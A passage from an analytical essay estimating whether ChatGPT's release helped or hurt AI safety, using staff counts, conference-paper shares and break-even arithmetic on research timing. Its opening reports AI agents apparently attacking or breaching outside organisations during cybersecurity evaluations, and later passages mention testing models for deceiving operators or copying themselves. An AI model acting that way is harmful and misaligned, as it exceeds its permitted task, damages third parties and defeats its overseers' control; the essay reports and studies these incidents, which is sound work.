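The pauses that followed did affect development. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. It paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments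 for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

These pauses show that a company can stop in the middle of a race, at least briefly. But they came after systems had misbehaved, and some of the training soon restarted. The pledge that Anthropic abandoned was supposed to take effect before anything went wrong.

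Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, treats racing as a problem that one company can't solve. He proposed placing outside evaluators in companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

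Competition has weakened caution, but restraint has also become more possible, and public attention deserves only part of the credit for the restraint. The incidents seem to have been the immediate cause of the pauses, and OpenAI would have had reason to contain agents that attack other companies even if the public had never heard of ChatGPT. Attention probably did more to make government requests and industry-wide coordination possible, since officials and rivals must believe there is a problem before they will act.

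Little of this can count for or against the release itself, because in both baselines the wake-up would have come by the middle of 2023, leaving governments and companies about three years to reach the same point by 2026. The record is still good evidence of how companies race.

### Entering a cost without a number

Nobody has a credible estimate of how much less careful developers will be in the 2030s because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Leaving this effect out would treat it as zero, and a made-up percentage would look more precise than it is. It is better to work out how large the loss of caution would have to be to change the result.

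Safety research helps only if developers use it. A method for detecting a deceptive system does little good if the company skips the check to meet a launch date. Suppose a field of 100 researchers has ten years until advanced AI without ChatGPT's release and nine and a half with it, and that the release adds 100 person-years of work by newcomers. The total is then 1,050 person-years with the release and 1,000 without it. If racing leads developers to use a smaller share of the research, the gain of 50 person-years disappears once that share falls by 50/1,050, or about 4.8%, relative to its original level. For example, using about 76% of the research instead of 80% would cancel the gain.

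These numbers are invented, but when the net gain is small compared with all the research done before advanced AI arrives, a small loss of caution can cancel it. The assessment should therefore report the net effect with no change in caution, along with the percentage loss of caution that would bring that effect to zero, so that readers can compare that percentage with the evidence.

For the GPT-4 baseline, zero loss is a sensible starting estimate, because GPT-4 would have alarmed Google about three months later anyway, and Microsoft and OpenAI were already in a hurry. A loss of a few per cent is possible, but that estimate needs a reason to think those three months still affect decisions years later. Zero is more doubtful for the rival baseline, where Google might have launched first under its own, stricter review and set a calmer example. For OpenAI's whole history, the loss could be much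 larger, since without the company there might have been fewer competitors or a different leader.

The release could also increase caution. If earlier public attention leads to regulation that forces developers to use a larger percentage of the research, the release could be beneficial even if the field lost person-years. Anyone who relies on this possibility should be able to name a rule or commitment that made developers more careful, and explain why it wouldn't have come a few months later anyway.

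## Estimating how much safety research was added

Safety research grew after ChatGPT came out. By one count, the number of technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, and safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences rose more than eightfold between 2022 and 2026. But the field had been growing for years before the release, and GPT-4 or a rival's chatbot would have caused some of the later growth anyway.

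ChatGPT could have added safety research by persuading researchers to work on safety, prompting governments to set up institutions, attracting money, or giving existing researchers better systems to study. These routes overlap because a new institute uses new money to hire new people, so adding up the institutes, the money and the people would count the same work three times.

### A researcher who changed his mind

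Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described how he came to doubt the direction of that work. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument that people could lose control of superhuman AI. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and carried on as before.

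When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than critical, because the best systems had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks. He thought his own current research might close the remaining gap, and he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the open letter calling for a pause, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

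Yoshua Bengio credits ChatGPT with starting his move towards safety research, and GPT-4 and his own research with much of the rest. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reported that he intended to move towards technical safety research. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that does this research. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists it with ten full-time staff.

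Without ChatGPT, Bengio would probably have had a similar shock from GPT-4. If that had delayed LawZero by 3.4 months, ChatGPT's release added a little under three person-years of safety work from those ten people. The gain would be larger if Bengio's standing drew others into the field, and smaller if his staff would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere.

### A safety institute that began as something else

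In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She repeated the phrase at Bletchley Park that November, according to *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, frightened American politicians into spending more on science, but it also started a space race, so ChatGPT's critics could use the same comparison.

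The Institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government first announced in a review of foreign and defence policy on 13 March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day, so that release can't have caused the announcement, though Microsoft's Bing chatbot may have contributed.

However, the taskforce wasn't yet mainly about safety. In April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced funding to give Britain its own capability in large AI models and to get them widely adopted. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure for the models and on buying AI for public services. They also wanted the models to be safe and reliable, partly because that would encourage businesses to use them.

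The emphasis changed over the next few months. In June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* quoted a minister who spoke of building "leadership in AI safety and development". In November, the taskforce's research team became the core of the new Institute, while the job of finding new uses for AI in the public sector stayed with Donelan's department. By then ministers had seen GPT-4, the open letter, and public warnings from Bengio and other prominent scientists. ChatGPT may well have led to the taskforce, but it's harder to argue that it alone turned the taskforce into a safety institute.

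Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on the taskforce, gave the UK Parliament a different explanation for the government's interest. He said extraordinary investment in AI over the previous 18 months had drawn the attention of the public and policymakers, and he mentioned ChatGPT as one of the powerful systems people could already use. If he is right, the investment that critics regret helped cause the public concern that Critch valued.

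The Institute does its own research and tests advanced models, including for the ability to deceive their operators or copy themselves. Leading AI companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the UK government wanted them to extend this to the Institute. In 2025, McAleese listed the Institute as having 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff, making it the largest entry in his technical list. The government that founded it stayed in office until July 2024, so if ministers had become concerned about AI three to six months later, they would still have had time to set up something similar.

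### Money that came late

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been the largest funder of AI safety. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Berger (2024), wrote that models "like ChatGPT" had captured public attention. He said the degree of interest had surprised his organisation, but the technology had not. He thought governments had become much more willing to act on AI risk, and recent progress had led him personally to expect AI to transform society more.

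Yet Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks, which cover pandemics as well as AI, hadn't increased much in 2023. Berger partly blamed slow hiring. Between 2019 and 2022 these grants had grown more than sevenfold while the staff responsible for them had only doubled, leaving too few people to pursue the new opportunities. The sevenfold growth also means that money for these causes was rising steeply before ChatGPT was released.

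The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release, which makes the funding record harder to interpret. FTX's charitable Future Fund had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimated that the collapse removed several hundred million dollars a year that people had expected the fund to give. Open Philanthropy's assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and later recovered part of the loss.

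This was unrelated to ChatGPT, but it reduced the money available to the field just as ChatGPT appeared. A simple comparison of total funding before and after the release will therefore understate any benefit. For Open Philanthropy's grants, the bias may go the other way, because Berger saw the gap that FTX left as a reason to spend more on catastrophic risks.

The later figures are much larger, though they use different definitions. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, and the 2024 total for all the funders it covers at about $111 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024, but that also includes security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). Coefficient Giving committed $351 million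 in 2025 under this broader definition and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists donations totaling about $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Some of the money appears twice, and many entries are guesses. For instance, the $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling the amount Longview had reported for the first half of the year.

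Most of this growth came at least two years after ChatGPT. Donors in 2026 were probably reacting to what AI could do in 2026, in which case it would have made little difference to them if people had started paying attention to AI slightly later than they did in 2023. The clearest financial link to ChatGPT is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit whose large stake in OpenAI would be worth far less if ChatGPT had failed. According to the bulletin's forecast, the foundation will give $250 million in 2026, but that money is also for biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people. ChatGPT's success also pays for OpenAI's capabilities research.

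### Whether researchers already had good enough models

Existing safety researchers had less to gain from ChatGPT than newcomers did. One participant in the discussion of Critch's post pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were available before ChatGPT, and that safety researchers knew about them and were already doing good work on them. The participant agreed that ChatGPT helped alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but didn't think researchers were working very differently because of it.

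This objection is strong for research that looks inside models. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its answers, so they need the numbers inside it, which neither the API nor the ChatGPT website provides. Researchers testing new training methods usually need those numbers too.

The objection is weaker for research on how a chatbot behaves in public. Millions of people tried to get around ChatGPT's refusals, which gave researchers many more attacks to study than a few thousand developers would have produced.

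Berger also gives examples of research on the newer systems. Open Philanthropy funded the groups behind two papers on language models and biological weapons. One found that the models could help people with little training develop new pathogens. The other, from the research organisation RAND, found that the models available at the time didn't increase the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for testing agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Berger said the invitation was a response to an "onslaught" of new models and tools over the previous year, so he wasn't crediting ChatGPT alone. Developers could build agents through the API anyway, without the chat window.

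In the GPT-4 baseline, researchers would have had a better model to study within four months, so having ChatGPT to study can't have added much to their safety research. But this reasoning doesn't apply to people who came from outside the field. For example, GPT-3 had existed for more than two years without changing Bengio's plans.

### Counting people

McAleese counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. In 2022 he estimated about 300 technical FTEs and 100 non-technical ones, in areas like policy and advocacy. For 2025 his estimates were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

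*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the size of the field by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each work on safety, based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. This misses researchers whose employers don't present themselves as safety organisations, including many academics. The figures for the listed organisations can also be wrong. The analysis gives Google DeepMind the equivalent of 30 full-time technical safety staff, but one reader thought the company's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the figures for past years kept being revised upwards, and suggested that the analysis might be undercounting the present field by 50–100%.

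A bigger problem for measuring growth is that the 2022 and 2025 totals come from different lists. The 2025 list has more organisations, so part of the increase comes from finding groups that already existed. Sorting that list by founding date gives a rough estimate of how much. Organisations founded by 2022 account for 386 technical FTEs, including 25 at groups that have since closed, and newer ones account for 243. On this list, the field grew from 386 FTEs to 604 with the closed groups left out, an increase of 56% rather than a doubling.

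But 56% is probably too low. McAleese assigned each organisation its 2025 size for every year since it was founded, so the estimate counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind even in 2010. This leaves out all the hiring at organisations that existed before ChatGPT, such as Anthropic. The true growth is likely between 56% and 100%.

The model he fitted in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, predicted 484 technical FTEs in 2025, 120 fewer than he eventually counted. It therefore predicted about three-fifths of the increase from 300 to 604. Even the other 120 may be partly the result of a better list. If we raise the forecast by the same proportion as the 2022 total, which went from 300 to 386, it becomes 623, slightly more than he found.

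The non-technical field seems to have grown faster, and McAleese's graphs show its growth speeding up around 2023. That would fit with ChatGPT having raised concern about AI mainly in public debate and policy. However, organisations founded since 2023 account for only 195 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in his table, including 50 at the European AI Office. The remaining 294 are at older organisations, nearly three times as many as he counted in 2022, and some of those organisations study AI much more broadly. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs in the table, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to governing transformative AI.

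### Counting papers

A 2026 research project looked at what researchers publish instead of where they work. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The project used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

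The last two columns of the table are simple projections, not the project's findings. They show what the safety share would have been if it had kept growing at its earlier rate.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share | Projected from 2020–22 | Projected from 2019–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% | – | – |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% | – | – |
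| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place in December. This has little effect on the share, because it is similar at all three conferences.

The number of safety papers grew far more than McAleese's staff count, and most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. The project checked the full text of the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers it could retrieve did. The list is incomplete, but the project estimated that it missed only about 10% of the links, far too few to explain the change. Many of the new papers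 presumably come from university researchers who also work on other subjects and whom McAleese would not count.

Conference papers are an incomplete record of the field because safety researchers publish much of their work as reports, preprints and blog posts. Some topics hardly appear at the conferences. The project found only nine papers in eight years on control, which means preventing harm from an AI system even if it is working against its developers. A rise in safety's share of conference papers may therefore partly reflect kinds of safety work that were previously published elsewhere moving into the conferences.

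### Subtracting the earlier trend

The projections start from the safety share in 2022, which was 0.96% before rounding, and assume that it keeps growing by the same percentage each year. Between 2020 and 2022 the share rose from 0.71% to 0.96%, or about 16% a year. Four more years at that rate give

0.96% × (0.96 / 0.71)² ≈ 1.8%.

Starting from 2019, when the share was 0.333%, the growth is about 42% a year, and the projection for 2026 is

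0.96% × (0.96 / 0.333)^(4/3) ≈ 3.9%.

The actual share was 8.3%, which is 4.4 to 6.6 percentage points above the trend. That excess is about 530 to 790 of the 999 safety papers in 2026.

The choice of starting year matters so much because the early years have very few safety papers. If the language model had classified 15 papers from 2019 as safety research instead of nine, the second projection would fall from 3.9% to 2.0%. Either way, the share in 2026 is at least twice the projection, so the trend before 2023 can't explain most of the growth since.

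The timing also fits a rise in interest in safety in late 2022 or early 2023. The share was barely above the faster trend in 2023, when some of the accepted papers predated ChatGPT because submissions to that year's ICLR were due by September 2022. The share then nearly tripled in 2024.

Yearly figures for papers, like those for spending, can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, so they don't establish that ChatGPT caused the excess. Machine-learning researchers as a whole also turned to language models, which brought new safety problems, such as users tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Some people who had studied attacks on image recognition may simply have switched to attacks on chatbots. Robustness to such attacks was the largest safety topic at the conferences until interpretability overtook it in 2023.

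### Discounting papers that matter little for severe risks

A paper can count as safety research and still do little to prevent a catastrophe. The project scored how central safety was to each paper, but not how much the paper might reduce extreme risks. The researchers considered scoring this too, but decided that language models were bad at judging it. They also noted that people's judgements could contradict each other.

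Over all eight years, the largest topics were interpretability with 657 papers, methods for training models to behave well with 457, and adversarial robustness with 298. Only 34 papers were about scheming and deception, and 55 tested for dangerous capabilities. Counting only those last two groups would be wrong, because interpretability could be essential for detecting deception. But a method that stops a chatbot from swearing should count for much less in this estimate than one that reveals a hidden goal.

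Discounting every paper equally would reduce the estimate of how much useful research the release added, but not the field's growth rate. The growth rate would fall if the newer papers were less relevant than the older ones, which is a reasonable worry because so many of them come from outside safety organisations. If an outside paper is worth a fifth as much as one with a link to a safety organisation, the 954 papers from 2026 are worth about 311 linked papers. Nobody knows whether a fifth is right, and some outside researchers surely do better work than some people at safety organisations.

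Some safety research may do harm. A reader of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* argued that work such as interpretability could increase the danger, since companies fund it partly because AI is more useful when they can steer it. Others would reply that nobody can make a powerful system safe without being able to steer it. The concern about harm is strongest for the papers on training methods, since RLHF has already been used to make AI both safer and more useful.

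### How much the release itself added

If ChatGPT only brought the wake-up forward by w months, it has left the field larger by about w months of growth. For papers, only growth above the earlier trend should count. Since 2023, that excess has grown by about 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points a year, depending on the projection. In the GPT-4 baseline, where w is 3.4 months, the release therefore accounts for 0.4 to 0.6 points of the 8.3% in 2026, or about 50 to 70 of the 999 papers. In the rival baseline, where w is six months, it accounts for about 85 to 125 papers. Both ranges are before any discount for relevance.

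The same calculation for staff gives 8.4 FTEs a month, since McAleese's technical total rose by 304 in three years. The part above his 2022 forecast rose by 3.3 FTEs a month.

| Measure | GPT-4 causes the wake-up (w = 3.4 months) | A rival releases first (w = 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, counting only growth above the 2022 forecast | 11 | 20 |
| Technical FTEs, counting all growth since 2022 | 29 | 51 |
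| Non-technical FTEs, counting all growth since 2022 | 38 | 67 |

The first row is the better guide for technical research, because the field was expanding before ChatGPT. It could still be too high, because a more complete list may explain the whole excess over the forecast. But if McAleese missed as many people as his reader suspected, its figures could be up to twice as large. The non-technical row is almost certainly too high, because it attributes all the growth to the wake-up and includes older organisations that he may have missed in 2022.

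The release would have added more than this if it also made the field grow faster afterwards, for example because ChatGPT impressed some researchers in a way that a Google product would not have. Bengio's account doesn't support this, since GPT-4 influenced him too. A reasonable estimate is that the release added about 10 to 50 technical FTEs, and most of those people would have joined the field within months anyway.

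## Comparing the safety gain with the lost time

ChatGPT's release probably added 10 to 50 technical safety researchers and brought advanced AI one week to three months closer. Whether the gain outweighed the loss depends on how much safety work could have been done in the lost time, and on whether a month of work in 2022 was as useful as a month of later work. It would be quicker to ask whether safety research has grown faster than capabilities research since the release, but the answer depends on what one counts.

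### Why growth rates mislead

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences grew by about 149% a year, and the number of other papers by about 32%. But safety staff may have grown more slowly than capabilities staff. McAleese's estimate of technical safety staff rose from about 300 to 604 over the same period, or 26% a year, while a commenter guessed that the capabilities field was growing by about 30–40% a year. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the yearly number of machine-learning papers doubled about every two years.

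Both staff figures are rough, because OpenAI's headcount includes lawyers and salespeople, and part of McAleese's 26% comes from finding groups he had missed in 2022. But safety staff may well have grown more slowly than capabilities staff while safety's share of papers multiplied, since most of the new papers come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations.

The definition of safety research matters even more. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrow definition that covered only work on highly capable systems and severe risks, and found that safety's share of papers at ten conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) used a much broader definition, in which "information hazards" were the largest topic, and found that the share rose only from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. Over those years, the share under the narrow definition grew sixfold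 at the three conferences.

Safety research started from almost nothing, so it could grow quickly and remain small. It grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of all AI research, even on a very broad definition, according to *Still a drop in the bucket* by ETO, a Georgetown group that tracks research output.

Four measures calculated from the same conference papers give quite different impressions:

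| Measure | Papers at the three conferences, 2022 to 2025 | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Safety papers up 149% a year, other papers up 32% | Whether interest in safety is spreading |
| Share | Safety up from 1.0% to 6.1% | How researchers divide their attention |
| Absolute gap | Other papers ahead by 4,902, then by 10,761 | Whether safety work keeps up with the volume of new methods to check |
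| Cumulative work since 2019 | Safety papers up from 114 to 1,329 | How much safety work exists by a given date |

Safety's share rose sixfold while the gap more than doubled, so an optimist and a pessimist can each quote a correct figure. (The other papers include work on fairness and reliability, so not all of them are about capabilities.)

The cumulative total of safety work is the most useful of the four measures for judging ChatGPT's release. If a safety problem takes a certain amount of work to solve, researchers need to have done that much by the time advanced AI arrives. The release could add to the total by getting people to work on safety earlier, but also reduce it by leaving them less time. The total counts a paper from 2019 the same as one from 2025, and the comparison depends heavily on whether the two should count equally.

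### A break-even rule

The early-work ratio (r) is the value of a month of safety work before the wake-up divided by the value of a month after it. We can use r to express everything in months of post-wake-up work.

The release adds w − D months between the wake-up and advanced AI, the same months by which it lengthens the race. In exchange, the field gives up w months before the wake-up, each worth r. The net gain is

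(w − D) − r·w = w(1 − r) − D,

which is positive when D is below w(1 − r).

In the GPT-4 baseline, w is 3.4 months. If r is 0.5 and D is 0.9 months, the top of Christiano's one-to-four-week range, the field gains about 0.8 months from the release. For OpenAI's whole history, w and D might both be 36 months. The period after the wake-up then stays the same length, but the field loses 36 early months, each worth half a month after the wake-up, for a net loss of 18 months.

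In 2023, Christiano gave an example in which the world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If later years are twice as valuable, the world breaks even. In the rule's terms, w is 12, D is 6 and r is 0.5, so the net gain is zero.

His example breaks even for a delay of any length, not just a year. If the release gives AI a head start of w months and a share s of it lasts, then D = s·w and the net gain is w(1 − r − s). The release helps if r + s is less than 1, and w affects only the size of the gain or loss. So whether the release was good or bad doesn't depend on whether Google was three months or a year behind OpenAI, unless a longer delay also changes r or s.

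The table shows the longest speed-up that the release could have caused without doing net harm:

| Early-work ratio (r) | GPT-4 causes the wake-up (w = 3.4 months) | A rival releases first (w = 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 months | 5.4 months |
| 0.5 | 1.7 months | 3.0 months |
| 0.75 | 0.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If half of the head start lasts, D is 1.7 months in the GPT-4 baseline and 3 months in the rival baseline, and in both the release breaks even at an r of 0.5. In the GPT-4 baseline, the release would be beneficial at Christiano's one to four weeks for any r below about 0.73. At Habryka's eight weeks, r would have to be below 0.46 there, and at his sixteen weeks no value of r would make the release beneficial, because the speed-up is longer than the delay.

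Even the favourable results are small. If advanced AI was ten years away in November 2022, a gain of 0.8 months is about 0.7% of the safety work done before then. Racing between developers would cancel that gain if it led them to use about 0.7% less of the research.

### If the field grows on its own schedule

The rule gives every month after the wake-up equal weight. But the safety field was already growing before ChatGPT. If it would have kept growing regardless of public attention, a speed-up removes the last months before advanced AI arrives, when the field is largest.

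Suppose AI safety research grows continuously at a rate of 25% a year and advanced AI is ten years away. About 24% of the decade's work happens in the tenth year. If advanced AI arrives a year early, researchers need about 32% more effort in each of the remaining nine years to reach the same total. If it arrives three years early, more than half of the work is lost, and researchers need about 135% more effort in each of the remaining seven years.

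More effort may also bring diminishing returns. If output grows with the square root of effort, a field has to quadruple its staff to double its output. The extra effort needed to make up for lost time then rises to 43% for one lost year and 217% for three.

| Speed-up (D) | Extra effort needed throughout | With square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 4% | 5% |
| 3 months | 7% | 9% |
| 1 year | 32% | 43% |
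| 3 years | 135% | 217% |

This arithmetic is only illustrative, because nobody knows that advanced AI was ten years away or that the field will grow at this rate. The figures also depend on how the growth is compounded. If effort rises in yearly steps of 25%, offsetting a one-year speed-up takes 29% more effort, and offsetting a three-year speed-up takes 121% more. If progress scales with the square root of effort, those figures become 41% and 200%.

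The first two rows can be compared with the number of researchers the release added. In the GPT-4 baseline, it added 11 to 29 technical FTEs, making the field about 2% to 5% larger in 2025 than it would have been. Offsetting a speed-up of 1.7 months requires about 4%. In the rival baseline, the release added 20 to 51 FTEs, or about 3% to 9%, and offsetting a speed-up of 3 months requires about 7%. This method, which uses staff counts instead of an estimate of r, also puts the release close to break-even.

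However, the required increase has to last until advanced AI arrives. In this model, the field would have almost 3,500 people by 2032, so an extra 29 would add less than 1%. The percentage increase from the release would last only if the people who joined early also helped the field grow, for instance by training others or founding organisations that keep hiring.

### What early work was worth

Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. He thought the average difference was smaller, presumably because a few early ideas turn out to be very useful. His break-even example used a factor of two. He expected that as the danger got closer, more people and money would go into safety and the research would become more useful.

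These reasons fit the rule well, because an earlier wake-up gives the field a head start on all later work. The months it gains therefore come at the end, when it has the most people and the best models to study. Comparing the 300 technical staff of 2022 with the 604 of 2025 gives an r of about 0.5 from headcount alone, and r will be lower if the field keeps growing.

One commenter on Critch's post went further and argued that most alignment research from before language models would have been a dead end. Earlier writers had tended to assume that an AGI would follow instructions literally, as a computer program does. Language models turned out to be much better at inferring what people mean. On this view, r is close to zero for those years, and OpenAI used up very little useful research time by bringing language models forward.

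Another participant restated this point, arguing that the time that matters runs from when researchers can make real technical progress to when AGI arrives, and that OpenAI moved both dates. They guessed that language models come a fairly predictable period before AGI, because such models are impressive and practical enough to drive its development. If so, w equals D, and the net result is −r·w. Even if earlier work was worthless, OpenAI's whole history could then at best break even.

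The dead-end argument is a weak defense of the release itself, because safety researchers were already working on language models by then. For the same reason, r should be higher for the winter of 2022–23 than for, say, 2015.

The earlier work also probably had some value. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces research directions through their main events, found that they usually get absorbed into other work and rarely end outright. Reward modelling, the scoring step in RLHF, had its last separate event in 2017 but continued under the RLHF name. The annual number of preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method became standard across the industry. Some early safety work therefore lasted very well, though it was also used to build ChatGPT.

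More abstract work has become much less prominent. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of the field's events between 2005 and 2013, but only 6% by 2024–26. This could be because researchers found abstract work useless or because companies hired people to study their products instead, and event counts don't show which.

When Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered the timing of work more generally, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant risks. An early researcher may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, do something others would have done anyway, or struggle with a problem that later tools make easy. He thought specific research done early could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

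But Ord thought some kinds of work were worth more early on. The sooner someone notices that the field is going in the wrong direction, the more good they do. Recruits can recruit others, so an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. He guessed that early work on direction or growth could produce ten times as much value.

A single value of r averages over this difference. If nine-tenths of early work is worth 0.1 and the other tenth is worth 10, the average is 1.09. Early months would then be worth more than later ones, and the release would fail the test even if it caused no speed-up. I would not take this average literally, since Ord was comparing work done decades apart and the three months before GPT-4 came out were not the early days of the field. The wake-up also brought in some people whom the movement would otherwise have had to recruit itself.

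Ord later added an argument from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing direct safety work early. If advanced AI comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so extra early work is worth more. A release that brings advanced AI closer therefore also raises the value of the early months it takes away.

### Research that needs calendar time

Extra researchers can make up for a lost month only if the work can be divided among them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, thinks much of the most important work can't be divided that way.

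His post *A note about differential technological development* answers researchers who justify advancing capabilities by saying that their work advances alignment more. He imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can work on side by side. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it also completes all 900 of the other person-years, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces.

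Soares classed research that observes how existing models behave as parallel, since many people can make observations at once. He classed theoretical work as serial, because a field may have to build on slightly wrong concepts before a new generation can see what's wrong with them. He thought 25 years was an optimistic estimate of how long that takes.

Soares also imagined a capabilities researcher who replies that safety will be easier when AGI is close, because there will be something dangerous to study and the best minds will take the problem seriously. Soares doubted that the world would react so sensibly. Even if it did, he thought, the field would get many more researcher-years but very few calendar years, and couldn't go through three generations of ideas in five years.

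For purely serial work, r is 1, because a month of research yields the same progress whether or not the public is paying attention. By the break-even rule, any speed-up is therefore a net loss for this work. If half of the value of safety research comes from serial work and r is 0.5 for the rest, the overall r is 0.75. The release would then break even in the GPT-4 baseline at a speed-up of a little under four weeks, close to the top of Christiano's range.

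Soares's example exaggerates the danger of losing a little time because it assumes that we know exactly how long the serial work takes. Suppose instead that the work is equally likely to take any length of time from zero to fifty years. Each month lost then reduces the chance of finishing in time by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A speed-up of 1.7 months lowers the chance by about 0.3 points, and one of three years lowers it by 6. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how the harm could rise steadily with the length of the speed-up.

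One of his readers objected that all the examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up a great deal when more people join, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle, and that many engineers could help once someone had worked out the basic approach.

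Another reader wanted numbers, because almost everything people do affects timelines a little and other effects may be much larger. This reader cared more about the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that time could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Someone replied that people will probably build superintelligence before they understand it, which would make this period negative.

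Another reader asked whether building AGI also has serial parts. If it does, speeding up only the parallel parts won't bring AGI much closer. This matters because the investment that followed ChatGPT mostly bought chips and people. If AGI still needs new ideas that take years to develop, that investment probably sped it up only a little. If developers only have to scale up and refine what they have, the investment sped it up more.

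Soares has also said that alignment researchers don't "stack". Talented newcomers tend to start new lines of research rather than help finish existing ones, so four times as many people don't finish in a quarter of the time. But more lines of research also improve the chance that one of them is excellent. One commenter simulated a case where a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, and found that the value of the best idea rose roughly in proportion to the number of people. Each idea still needs some minimum time to produce results, but I think that is the only part of Soares's argument that holds up. ChatGPT could have helped serial research by attracting someone with a better starting point, but it couldn't shorten the work that followed.

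Nobody knows how long that minimum is. Ord listed serial depth among the reasons to start early but was less certain of it than of the others, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. If two years is typical, a field with a decade left can lose a few weeks and still have ample time. If Soares's 25 years is closer, the field may already have been too late in 2022.

### Automated safety research

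AI systems have started to do some safety research. If they can do most of it, an hour of human research in 2022 may contribute little compared with the research they can do in the last years before advanced AI arrives.

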